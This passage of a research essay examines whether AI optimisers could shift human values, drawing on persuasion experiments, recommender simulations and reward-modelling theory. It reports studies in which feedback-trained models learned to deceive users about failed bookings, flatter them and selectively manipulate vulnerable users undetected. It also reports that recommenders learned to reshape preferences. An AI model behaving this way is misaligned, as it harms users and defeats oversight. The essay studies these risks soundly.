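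If somebody else forces a change in a person's values, her existing values give her a motive to resist but not the means. Children have few settled values with which to judge the ones they are given, so an optimiser that could shape upbringing would meet much less of this resistance.

Self-protection therefore works best against changes that people can see coming and are free to decline. It probably helped the people in the Dutch panel, because the advertisers and politicians around them were mostly easy to recognise. A strong optimiser would have an incentive to avoid the kinds of change that people refuse.

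### What a larger search can find

The argument's third step is that a strong optimiser could find much stronger means of influence. This step often rests on a general picture of intelligence. An interview with the AI safety researcher Max Harms, published by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, describes intelligence as a kind of steering towards some goal. On this picture, something much smarter than humans might drive them to extinction or "reshape us towards whatever it cares about". But an optimiser can only use means of influence that exist. Even a very strong one could fail to change Maria's values if no message would change them.

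Suppose a chain of shops wants Maria to care less about her father, and measures her concern for him on a scale from 0 to 100. The messages it could send would change her concern by zero points on average, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of one point. Most would do almost nothing, and some would backfire. To make things easy for the chain, suppose also that it can foresee each message's effect and sends only the best one it finds.

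If the effects follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, statisticians can say how good the best of n messages will be on average. No exact formula exists, but Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a close approximation for n between 2 and 100 million:

expected best of n = (0.2069 × ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴ standard deviations above the mean

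For 1,000 messages, ln n is 6.91 and its logarithm is 1.93. The bracket comes to 1.342, and its fourth power is about 3.2. So by searching through 1,000 messages, the chain can lower Maria's concern by about 3.2 points out of 100.

If the effects instead have a heavy tail, extreme results are still rare, but much less rare than in a bell curve. A power law is a common example. In the one used here, the share of messages with an effect above x is proportional to 1/x³, so doubling x makes such messages eight times rarer. In a bell curve, going from 4 to 5 standard deviations makes them about a hundred times rarer. The table compares the two, with the power law adjusted to have the same mean and standard deviation as the bell curve.

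| Messages searched | Bits of optimisation | Best message, normal | Best message, power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 3.2 | 14 |
| 1,000,000 | 20 | 4.9 | 155 |

The same 20 bits of optimisation lower Maria's concern by less than 5 points in one case and remove it completely in the other, where the calculated drop of 155 points is larger than the whole scale. Real effects also have a ceiling, so no power law can hold forever. Strong optimisers could still disrupt human values if the power law holds up to changes large enough for us to call them a disruption.

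Ten messages give almost the same result under both distributions, so neither a persuader who has tried a handful of approaches nor a researcher who studies him can tell which distribution he is drawing from. The campaign experiments have the same limitation. They are good evidence about typical campaign contact but poor evidence about a one-in-a-million message.

If the tail is thin, extra search soon yields little more. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, a technical guide, gives an upper bound of √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the mean for the expected maximum of n draws from a normal distribution, which grows extremely slowly with n. Even the best of ten billion messages would be only about 6.4 standard deviations above the mean.

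A theorem from a model of how people discover new ideas explains the difference. Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, shows that after K independent draws, the chance that the next one beats the best so far is about 1 in K, whatever the distribution. But the size of the improvement depends on the tail. The best draw grows in proportion to the square root of log K for a normal distribution, which has a thin tail, and in proportion to K^(1/β) for a heavy-tailed power law with exponent β, which is 3 in the table.

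Jones also gives a reason not to rely too much on thin tails. New ideas are often combinations of old ones, and the number of possible combinations grows quickly. If a message can include or leave out each of N ingredients, such as a childhood memory or a certain tone of voice, there are 2^N possible messages. Twenty ingredients give about a million messages, and a thousand give about 10^301. If each of those 10^301 messages were an independent draw from a normal distribution, the best would lie roughly 37 standard deviations above the mean.

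No process could try so many messages one at a time. An optimiser would have to work out which combinations were promising, which Jones compares to chess players finding the best line among a rapidly growing number of possibilities. We don't know whether anyone can do this with human values. Also, messages that share ingredients are not independent, and a bell curve that fits ordinary messages may not hold 37 standard deviations from the mean.

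The calculation also assumed that the chain could foresee every effect. In reality it would have to choose messages by estimating their effects, and an extreme estimate can be badly wrong. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) illustrates this with a simulation in which each option's score was its true value plus an error. The researchers picked the highest-scoring of up to 65,536 options and repeated this 100 times. When the errors were normally distributed, the true value of the chosen option rose steadily with the number of options. When the errors came from an extremely heavy-tailed distribution, the chosen option was never much better than average, because the search had mostly found large errors.

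So heavy-tailed message effects help a persuader, but heavy-tailed errors in his estimates of those effects can ruin his search. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) finds that picking the best of n options avoids the severe version of this failure when the tails are only moderately heavy, which excludes power laws.

Some evidence suggests that real influences can have fat tails. In *A/B Testing with Fat Tails*, Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2018) studied how companies should test new ideas, such as changes to a website, when most of the gains might come from a few rare successes. They measured the quality of ideas tested on Microsoft's search engine Bing and found "extremely fat tails", according to an abstract reproduced in the marketing newsletter *The inequality of A/B testing*. With tails like these, they advise trying many more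 ideas with smaller tests, which a strong optimiser would be well placed to do.

Changing a search engine is very different from changing what someone loves, and the gains from a successful redesign may have nothing to do with anyone's values. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) suggests how heavy tails might arise in a case closer to human values. A recommendation system on a social network changes its users, who then supply the data it learns from. The paper argues that this feedback might make the gap between the system's performance in tests and in use heavy-tailed. This is a conjecture, and even if it is right, a gap in performance is not the same as an effect on values.

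Whether a strong optimiser could change human values therefore depends not just on its search power, but on how many extreme influences exist and how well it can recognise them. We can't conclude from the chain's thousand failures that no such influence exists, or from a machine's intelligence that one does.

### Defence by AI advisers

People might have help against strong optimisers. If one AI system can find the message most likely to change what Maria cares about, another might recognise that message and warn her. It could tell her what a pill would do before she took it or, like Gandhi's friend, hold her to a limit she had set. It could also compare what she says now with what she said five years ago and point out a slow change she had missed. Refusal fails mostly when people do not notice or understand a change, and such an adviser would help them notice and understand it.

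An aligned AI would also have reason to be careful, since most people do not want their values corrupted. In the online discussion about adversarial examples, one participant asked why such a system would not foresee the problem and avoid it. The reply was that it might face choices it could not settle without consulting the person it served, and might have no way to ask that was certain not to influence the answer. The system might then be so cautious that it did almost nothing useful or, with less caution, corrupt the person's values despite trying not to.

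Deliberate attacks are also difficult to defend against because the attacker has the clearer task. He can check whether Maria has started to behave as he wants and adjust his approach until she does. Her adviser has to separate manipulation from information and honest argument, and nobody has a reliable test for that. Blocking everything that might change her mind would protect her values from attack, but it would also stop her from learning that she had been wrong about something. The adviser has one important advantage, though, because Maria can cooperate with it. She can say in advance which kinds of influence she would object to and answer questions honestly.

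An adviser could also protect Maria without classifying any message, by limiting how many attempts outsiders get. In the example of the shops, cutting the search from a million messages to a thousand reduces the best message from 155 standard deviations to 14 under the power law, and from 4.9 to 3.2 under the normal distribution, so the limit helps most in the dangerous case. But it works only if the attacker has to learn by trying messages on her. An attacker with an accurate model of her could test messages on the model instead and send her only one.

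Finally, an adviser that decides which arguments reach Maria would itself have a lot of influence over what she comes to care about. If its target differed slightly from what she would endorse on reflection, she would have trouble finding out, because she would be relying on that adviser to tell her.

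## Persuasion by systems better at it than people

In text conversations, AI systems now change people's minds more than any group of human persuaders researchers have tested them against. Persuasion is a partial test of the argument in the last section, because an optimiser stronger than people already exists for this one task. However, most of the experiments have measured factual beliefs, political attitudes or donations, and only a few have measured anything close to values.

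Suppose a campaign uses a chatbot to persuade Maria that the city should close her father's street to cars. The chatbot might be more persuasive than a human volunteer for at least four reasons. It could draw on more evidence. It could tailor its case to her, for instance by mentioning her father's health. It would never lose patience, however many objections she raised. And its developers could have trained it on thousands of earlier conversations to favour the kinds of reply that had worked. Experiments strongly support the advantage from evidence, but give only some support for the advantage from training and a little for the one from tailoring. Researchers have barely tested the effect of patience.

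### AI against champion debaters

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several leading AI models with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 listeners. In three of the experiments, listeners rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed the proposal by text for about 14 minutes with an AI system or a person, without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A control group discussed a non-political topic with an AI system. The table gives the average change in agreement compared with that group.

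| Persuader | Shift towards the proposal (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI systems | about 13 |

The debaters had a good chance to win. All 56 had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policies, spent about eight paid hours researching them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them spent eight hours with a coaching tool. It let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said at any point in their own conversations. The coaching did not significantly improve their results.

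The debaters wrote about 54 words per message in a minute and a half, while the AI systems wrote 294 words in under a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to the debaters' length and speed, it was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. The limit also cut the number of checkable factual claims the AI made in a conversation from about 37 to about 12.

In the fourth experiment, 2,888 people received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with the control conversation, talking to a canvasser raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and talking to the AI system raised it by 21.3 pence.

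This change in behaviour need not involve a change in values. The AI system was instructed to explain what each donation would achieve. Someone who already cares about children can give more after learning that the money would do more good than she had thought.

### Evidence, tailoring and training

The number of claims probably explains most of the AI systems' lead. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier and larger study, found similar evidence. It tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues, and told the models to use one of eight strategies. Models told to provide facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own moral values, did worse than the plain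 instruction to persuade.

Tailoring the model's arguments to the listener added only 0.43 points of persuasion on average, and no method of tailoring added more than one point. In some versions the model knew the listener's starting opinion and reasons, and in others it also knew details such as age and party. These comparisons measure the effect of giving the model a profile, but in any conversation it can also respond to what the listener says. A conversation with the AI moved people 41% to 52% more than reading a 200-word message from the same model. Some of that difference may come from answering objections as they arise, although a conversation also has room for more facts.

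To test the effect of training, the researchers used 56,283 earlier conversations to build a model that predicted how much a reply would change the listener's mind. At each turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect, a small version of the best-of-n search described earlier. This method added 2.3 points to the persuasive effect of two open models, which anyone can download and modify, but only about 0.6 points on average to models that companies had already trained heavily. A small open model improved from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as a much larger commercial one.

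That result is worrying if the concern is who can obtain a persuasive system. It is much weaker evidence about the limits of persuasion, because a search over a dozen or so replies is very small. The predictor also targeted immediate changes of opinion, and no one has published an attempt to train a system to produce lasting changes in what people value.

Whether patience makes a system more persuasive has been tested even less thoroughly. In the 2026 experiments, the slowed-down AI kept people talking for an average of 6.4 exchanges, compared with 4.7 for the coached debaters, but was no more persuasive than they were. No conversation went beyond ten exchanges, though. A system that returned to the subject every day for a year might be more persuasive, or it might just annoy people.

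Models that made more claims also made more false ones. In the 2025 study, telling one version of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to use facts lowered the share of its claims that were accurate from 78% to 62%. Lying doesn't seem to be what persuades people, since telling a model to make up information did not make it more persuasive. David Rand, who worked on the study, made the same point in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. In the 2026 experiments, though, listeners could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, and both kinds were associated with about the same amount of persuasion.

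### Votes and petitions

AI models can shift voters' views of candidates, which people might defend more firmly than their opinion on a policy they have rarely thought about. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned voters to talk with an AI model that argued for one of the two leading candidates around the 2024 presidential election in the United States and the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland. A model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale, which is more than video advertisements typically achieve. In Canada and Poland, the effects on voters who opposed the model's candidate were closer to 10 points.

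The AI experiments can't be compared fairly with the field experiments described earlier, although even 4 points looks like a lot when ordinary campaign contact had no measurable effect on average. Those campaigns had to reach people at home who had not asked to hear from them. The voters in the AI experiments had agreed to take part and, as Nature Asia (2025) notes, knew that the AI would try to persuade them. The experiments also measured people's stated preferences, which can move several points without changing anyone's vote.

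Changes in attitude may not predict changes in behaviour. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) collected 17,950 responses on outcomes that included signing real petitions and giving to charity. AI conversations raised petition signing by 19.7 percentage points, but the conversations that changed attitudes most were not reliably the ones that changed behaviour most. If a shift on an attitude scale is a poor guide to whether someone will sign a petition, it is probably an even poorer guide to whether her values have changed.

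### Conspiracy beliefs

Much of the current interest in AI persuasion goes back to *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). Many psychologists thought conspiracy beliefs met deep needs and would resist evidence, but the study tested whether the evidence had been too weak or too general. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they believed, and GPT-4 Turbo argued against it with facts suited to that person's reasons. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later.

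*Science*, which published the study, has since issued an expression of concern about its data. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the screening of participants did not match the published description and that a coding error had added extra rows to the public dataset. Costello and colleagues released corrected data in September 2026. The main results, now based on 2,044 believers with complete answers, still show a reduction of about 20%. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the finding in two independent experiments (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*).

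*Just the facts*, an experiment with 1,297 people, varied the chatbot dialogue in eight ways and found that it still reduced conspiracy beliefs in most versions. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* tested 955 people and found that the method works even when they think they are talking to a human, so it does not depend on special trust in machines. New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* describes two experiments with 1,514 Americans who held conspiracy beliefs about a very recent attack on a politician or activist. The chatbot could counter these beliefs too, although it had far less evidence to draw on.

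A belief in a conspiracy is a belief about facts, so none of this shows that anyone's values changed. The psychologist Robbie Sutton made a related objection in Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone’s belief in conspiracy theories*. He argued that the longings that draw people to conspiracy theories remain when the belief weakens, and pointed out that most participants still believed their theory afterwards. Someone who wants to feel that they know what others don't can give up one theory and look for another.

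### From beliefs to values

A persuader who works mainly by supplying facts poses only a limited threat to people's values, because facts can help people find better ways to get what they want but cannot by themselves determine what they want.

This limit isn't absolute, because how much people care about others partly depends on what they believe about them, as the history of slavery shows. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues ran a similar debunking experiment with 1,224 people. Belief in the theories fell, and participants who started with an unfavourable view of Jews came to see them more favourably. An attitude to a group is not quite a value, but it is closer to one than a belief about who shot a president is.

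Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, tested whether a chatbot could change people's moral judgements. They asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate how immoral certain acts were on a nine-point scale, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. Participants then discussed some of the cases with a chatbot instructed to push their rating towards the other end of the scale. When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and was 6.8 two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and was 4.7 after two weeks. Ratings for cases discussed with a neutral chatbot did not change significantly.

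Despite the title, these are judgements of particular cases, and someone can decide that a promotion was less wicked than she thought without caring less about fairness. The chatbot always pushed high ratings down and low ratings up, but extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle by chance when people answer again, which could be mistaken for persuasion. Teng and colleagues report checks that rule this out. But only 47 people returned for the follow-up, and only about half of the participants contributed to the result on strictness, so the study needs a larger replication.

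Only one of these experiments measured the broad priorities that long-term panels track. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) gave 200 American adults three real dilemmas and asked them to write advice on each. Participants filled in a version of Schwartz's questionnaire after each dilemma. For the second dilemma, three groups could talk it through with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, and a fourth read a fixed AI-generated text. The researchers told the chatbots not to recommend an action or argue for any value.

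Even so, all three chatbot groups moved towards personal concerns, such as achievement and power, and away from concern for others and for order. The shift was 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations compared with the group that only read. By the third dilemma, which everyone handled without AI, the shift had almost disappeared.

Rahman and colleagues interpret this as a change in which values people had in mind while thinking, with little change in how they ranked those values overall. That seems right, given how quickly the effect faded. A conversation about a job offer in another city may just make someone think more about her career. The effect could still matter if she accepts the job that afternoon, because the decision can last after her thinking has returned to normal.

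Values may be less resistant than this suggests. Rahman and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which a 30-minute intervention designed to change people's values still had a detectable effect four weeks later. The chatbots in their own study were not trying to change anyone's values, so it is better evidence about accidental influence than about what a system could do deliberately.

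No published study seems to have measured people's basic values before and after months or years of using AI. This is a serious gap, because ordinary use consists of many conversations over a long time. The numbers needed for such a study are manageable. If researchers randomly assigned people to use AI or go without it, the size of each group would be roughly:

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1 − r²) ÷ d²

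Here d is the smallest shift worth detecting, in standard deviations, and r is the correlation between people's answers at the start and the end. The other constants give an 80% chance of detecting a real shift at the usual threshold for statistical significance. In earlier panels, r was about 0.56 over one to two years. To detect a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation, each group would need about 1,100 people, and the main difficulty would be finding that many willing to give up AI for a year.

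### How long the effects last

Follow-ups give very different answers depending on what moved.

| What moved | Time since the conversation | Effect remaining | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value priorities | One task later | None detectable | Rahman and colleagues |
| Moral judgements of particular cases | Two weeks | All of it | Teng and colleagues |
| Policy attitudes | One month | 36% to 42% | Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 |
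| Preferred candidate | More than a month | About a third | Lin and colleagues |
| Conspiracy beliefs | Two months | Still present | Costello and colleagues |
| Donations | Four and a half months | None detectable | Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 |
| Policy attitudes | Five to ten months | 14% | Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 |

By the longest follow-up, the AI systems' effect on policy attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This looks a lot like the settled dispositions that Kiley and Vaisey found in American survey data, although a small part of the AI systems' effect seems to last. If it had kept shrinking by 60% a month, almost none would have been left after ten months, but about a seventh remained.

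Changes in conspiracy beliefs may last longer than changes in policy views because people who learn that a piece of evidence was false seldom hear a good case for it again, while voters keep hearing both sides of a policy debate. This is a guess, and the studies differ in too many other ways to test it.

Much depends on whether the effects of repeated conversations add up. If each of ten conversations had a lasting effect of 1.9 points, together they would move someone by 19 points, more than any single conversation in these experiments did on average. But if the second conversation mostly repeated the first, ten might have little more lasting effect than one. Hackenburg and colleagues list this as a question for future research.

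### Whether better models persuade more

Larger models tend to be slightly more persuasive. In the 2025 study, a tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model was associated with a gain of about 1.6 points. At that rate, a model trained with a hundred times the computing power of the leading models of the time would add only about 3 points. Among models that companies had trained by their own methods, Hackenburg and colleagues found no reliable link between size and persuasiveness. Two versions of GPT-4o of the same size differed by 3.5 points, so the later stages of training mattered more than a tenfold increase in computing power.

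The more recent results don't suggest a sudden jump either. The best model in the 2025 study moved people by 11.8 points, and the mostly newer models in the 2026 experiments moved them by about 13. The issues and instructions differed, so this is only a rough comparison.

There is also reason to expect the advantage from supplying more facts to run out. Going from about 12 claims per conversation to about 37 raised persuasion by roughly 4 points. Persuasion rose with the logarithm of the number of claims, so another 4 points would require tripling them again, to about 114, or one every seven seconds in a 14-minute conversation. People can't read much faster than that, however intelligent the system is.

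AI systems have so far persuaded people mostly by saying more. If they keep improving by that method, their persuasiveness will probably level off well short of anything that would threaten human values. A much more capable system might find a different method, such as choosing the one fact that matters most to a listener or building a relationship with her over years. The existing trend is weak evidence about how well either would work.

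### People who can walk away

Everyone in these experiments had agreed to talk, usually for pay. In the 2025 study, participants had to stay for only two exchanges, but the average conversation lasted seven. They evidently found the discussion tolerable once it had started, but Maria still might not choose to spend a quarter-hour of her free time arguing about traffic with a campaign's chatbot.

For this reason the experiments probably overstate what a campaign could do by sending chatbots to strangers, but they may understate the influence of an assistant that people already use. If Maria asks a chatbot about her father's diet, her job and her Sundays, it could influence her even if she isn't willing to hear a political argument. She may also trust it more than the participants trusted an unfamiliar chatbot. In the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, people's priorities shifted for a while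 after a chatbot only helped them think through a stranger's dilemma.

Outside an experiment, people can also consult a second system, which should help with factual claims. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), journalists asked popular chatbots 30 questions based on false stories from China, Iran and Russia, and the chatbots corrected the falsehood about three-quarters of the time. If a persuasive system succeeds by making many claims, some of them false, another system could catch a good share of the false ones.

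A second opinion is less useful against an influence that involves no false claims. In the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all shifted people's priorities in nearly the same direction, even though they come from three competing companies. Maria could ask one of them to check another's facts, and both could still leave her thinking a little more about her career and a little less about her father.

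## Systems rewarded for what people come to want

Nobody rewarded the chatbots in that experiment for shifting people's priorities, but many AI systems get a score based on how people respond to them, such as clicks, viewing time or thumbs-up ratings. A system can raise its score by giving people more of what they already like, or by changing what they like to something easier to supply. If changing people raises the score more, a strong optimiser could end up doing that even though its makers only wanted satisfied users.

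A system can change what people want without anyone intending it. Suppose a news site tests a hundred feed settings and keeps the one that produces the most clicks over a year. One setting happens to make readers a little angrier each week, and angry readers click more. The site keeps that setting, and its developers may never notice that their readers have changed.

### When the judge can change

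Developers usually describe this kind of training as a Markov decision process. At each step the system observes a situation, takes an action and receives a reward calculated by a formula called the reward function. Training searches for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total reward. The formula is fixed, which amounts to assuming that people never change their minds about what is good.

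Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop that assumption. Their "dynamic reward" version has five parts:

- S, the situations that can arise
- Θ (theta), the states of mind the person could be in
- A, the actions open to the system
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability of each next situation and next state of mind, given the current ones and the action
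- R_θ, a separate reward function for each state of mind θ

An action can now change θ, and θ determines how the person scores everything that follows. This makes no difference if every state of mind the person could reach favours the same policy. Otherwise, Carroll and colleagues call the problem normatively ambiguous, meaning that a best policy cannot be calculated until somebody decides which state of mind's scores count.

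In this model, a person's state of mind, θ, includes beliefs and emotions as well as preferences. A system can therefore change θ without changing the person's values, for example by making them hungry. The model's implications for human values depend on which parts of θ a real system can change and how long those changes last.

### Ten days of news

Suppose Maria reads a news feed for ten days. At first, she gives 1 point to a day of calm news and 0 to a day of outrage. But a single day of outrage would leave her craving more, and she would then give 2 points to a day of outrage and 0 to a day of calm news.

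A feed that shows Maria calm news for all ten days earns 10 points. A feed that shows her outrage from the start earns nothing on the first day and 2 points on each of the other nine, for a total of 18. Under her original preferences, Maria would have given each day of outrage 0 points.

The best policy depends on which Maria does the scoring:

| Whose scores count | Best policy | Total |
|---|---|---|
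| Maria as she is on each day | Outrage from day one | 18 |
| Maria as she was at the start | Calm news throughout | 10 |
| Maria as she is at the end | Outrage from day one | 20 |
| Maria as she would have been without the feed | Calm news throughout | 10 |

The third total is higher than the first because the Maria who craves outrage also approves of day one when she looks back. When she judges at the end, the change is worthwhile even if the feed runs for only one day, because it would earn 2 points instead of 1.

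Scoring by Maria's original preferences seems the obvious choice only because she started out calm. Suppose she instead started out craving outrage but, without the feed, would have calmed down after five days. If the feed is scored by her starting preferences, its best policy is to show her outrage for all ten days, which earns 20 points. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in, because the system holds a person to her initial preferences. If the feed is scored by the preferences she would have had without it, the best policy is five days of outrage followed by five of calm, which earns 15 points. The feed would switch to calm news on day six even if its earlier posts had kept her craving outrage and she now found calm news dull.

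Scoring outcomes by a person's original preferences can also give a system an incentive to change that person. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that scored everything by his original ambition would push him to become a poet and remain one, even though he would by then score every day negatively.

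No formula can settle this from the numbers alone. If the calm news were pop songs, and the outrage were a difficult kind of music that people enjoy only after a dull first lesson, the points would be the same, but most people would think the system had done Maria a favour. Carroll and colleagues point out that changing the story behind an example can reverse our judgement of the influence without changing the mathematics.

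They also consider a more cautious rule, which permits a policy only if every version of the person would think it at least as good as having no system. Suppose each Maria rates a day of news that only the other likes at −2. The calm Maria accepts a mix of c calm days and o days of outrage only if c is at least twice o. The other Maria accepts it only if o is at least as large as c. Both conditions hold only when c and o are zero, so the rule permits only an empty feed.

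Carroll and colleagues compare eight such rules and find that each either leads to undesirable influence in some cases or is so cautious that the system would often do nothing. They remain somewhat hopeful, because people manage to help friends whose wishes change without a theory of how to do it.

### How far ahead the system looks

Whether it pays to change someone also depends on how long the system has to benefit. Over one day, the outrage feed loses to the calm one by 0 to 1. Over two days they tie at 2, and from the third day the outrage feed is ahead. If making Maria crave outrage took k days at 0 points instead of one, it would pay whenever the total number of days H satisfied

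2 × (H − k) > H, which means H > 2k

So a change that took a year would be worth making only if the system's score covered more than two years. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for cases where a person has two possible states of mind and can't return to the first after leaving it. A system scored by the person's current preferences will always have a reason to make the change if it looks far enough ahead and the best long-run average score is higher after the change than without it.

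The period over which a system is rewarded matters for values in particular, because evidence from panel studies suggests that values usually change slowly. A system that maximises today's clicks would gain little reward by spending years changing a reader's priorities. One that maximises subscriptions over ten years might gain more, if it could predict the effects that far ahead.

Optimising over a short period causes a different problem. Clickbait gets clicks today but loses the site some of its readers' trust later, and a system that ignores the later loss will keep using it. Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube explored training its recommendations over longer periods partly to avoid clickbait. Optimising over a longer period therefore removes some incentives to influence people but creates others.

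### Simulated readers and simulated users

An incentive matters only if the system learns to act on it. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tested this on simulated readers whose tastes could drift towards whatever they expected the feed to show them. Readers with certain tastes made more predictable choices, so a feed could get more engagement from them.

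The researchers compared a short-sighted recommender with one they trained to maximise engagement over ten steps. The far-sighted one earned more engagement, 7.49 against 5.71, and drove almost all the readers to the same tastes. Its choices scored −0.08 when judged by the readers' original tastes, compared with 1.99 for the short-sighted recommender. This is close to Maria's case, where the original reader would give the winning feed 0.

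The simulation shows that a system can learn this strategy through ordinary training, without anyone pointing it out. It can't show how often this happens in real feeds, because Carroll and colleagues deliberately built an environment that rewarded manipulation. They also define a preference as whatever drives an immediate choice, which is very different from what someone cares about over the long term.

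Language models can learn to exploit the people who rate them as well. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, repeatedly trained a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other language models played the users. The conversations covered four settings, and in each the model learned a different way to get better ratings:

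- With users who wanted support for a harmful habit, it encouraged the habit.
- When a booking tool failed, it claimed that the booking had gone through or talked the user out of the trip.
- With users unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, it left out the risks.
- On political questions, it agreed with whatever the user seemed to think, however extreme.

The model had started with safety training and behaved well in nearly all of these cases. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

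Williams and colleagues then made most users in the therapy conversations reward good advice. Even when only 2% would reward harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from clues in the conversation and treated everyone else properly. This behaviour is easy to miss, because someone who checked 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance (0.98 to the 50th power) of seeing no vulnerable users. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed no difference either.

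Most of these tricks exploit people's existing weaknesses without changing what they want. The smoking case comes closest to the outrage feed. The simulated user took the harmful step, enjoyed it, and rated the rest of the conversation more highly, so changing what the user did improved later scores. Williams and colleagues call this setup unrealistic. They also tried training over as many as ten steps but saw no significant increase in harm compared with one or two, which they attribute to an unstable training method. These experiments are therefore good evidence that feedback can teach a model to deceive and flatter, but weak evidence that it can teach a model to reshape anyone's values.

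### The flattering chatbot

OpenAI ran into a milder version of this problem with real users after it updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. Users soon complained that the chatbot praised almost anything they said. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on sycophancy* that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company's admission that the update's changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

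Before the launch, some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but the update did well in trials with a small share of users. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article in an AI newsletter, reports that these results persuaded OpenAI to go ahead. The trials and the new reward both relied on whether people liked the answers, so they missed the same problem. OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

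Flattery satisfies a wish for approval that nearly everyone already has, so the episode isn't evidence that users' values changed. But in experiments with 1,604 people, the computer scientist Myra Cheng and her colleagues found that flattering advice about a personal conflict left people more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. Participants also rated the flattering answers more highly and were more willing to use that chatbot again. A system trained on such ratings would learn to keep flattering people, even if this harmed their relationships.

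In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction instead. This should help with flattery that people come to resent, as a longer view helps with clickbait. It would not prevent influence that left people permanently satisfied, and by the reasoning about horizons it could increase the reward for changing users slowly. If Maria's assistant gradually led her to care less about her father, and she was happier for it, a measure of long-term satisfaction would count the change as a success.

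### Experiments on real feeds

Social media feeds have had years to influence people, but the largest experiments have mostly found that changing a feed has little or no effect on users' attitudes. During the 2020 American election campaign, academic researchers worked with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, to show some users posts in the order they were posted instead of the usual ranking. Over three months, these users spent much less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes and their hostility to the other party did not measurably change. In a related experiment on more than 23,000 Facebook users, the researchers cut posts from like-minded sources by about a third, and attitudes again changed little.

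These results count against the idea that an engagement-ranked feed continuously maintains people's attitudes. They are weaker evidence about how those attitudes formed, since most participants had already used such feeds for years. A 2023 experiment on X, formerly Twitter, illustrates the difference between forming attitudes and maintaining them. Over seven weeks, people whom researchers switched from a chronological feed to X's ranked feed became somewhat more conservative on several issues. Those switched the other way showed no comparable shift back. People who had used the ranked feed had started following new accounts, and they kept following them after the ranking stopped.

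Even on X, party loyalty and hostility towards opponents did not measurably change, but opinions did shift on current questions such as the war in Ukraine and the criminal investigations into Donald Trump. The field evidence therefore suggests that existing feeds can change political opinions, sometimes in a way that is hard to undo, but there is no sign in it that they have changed what people fundamentally care about. This evidence covers only adults, over weeks or months.

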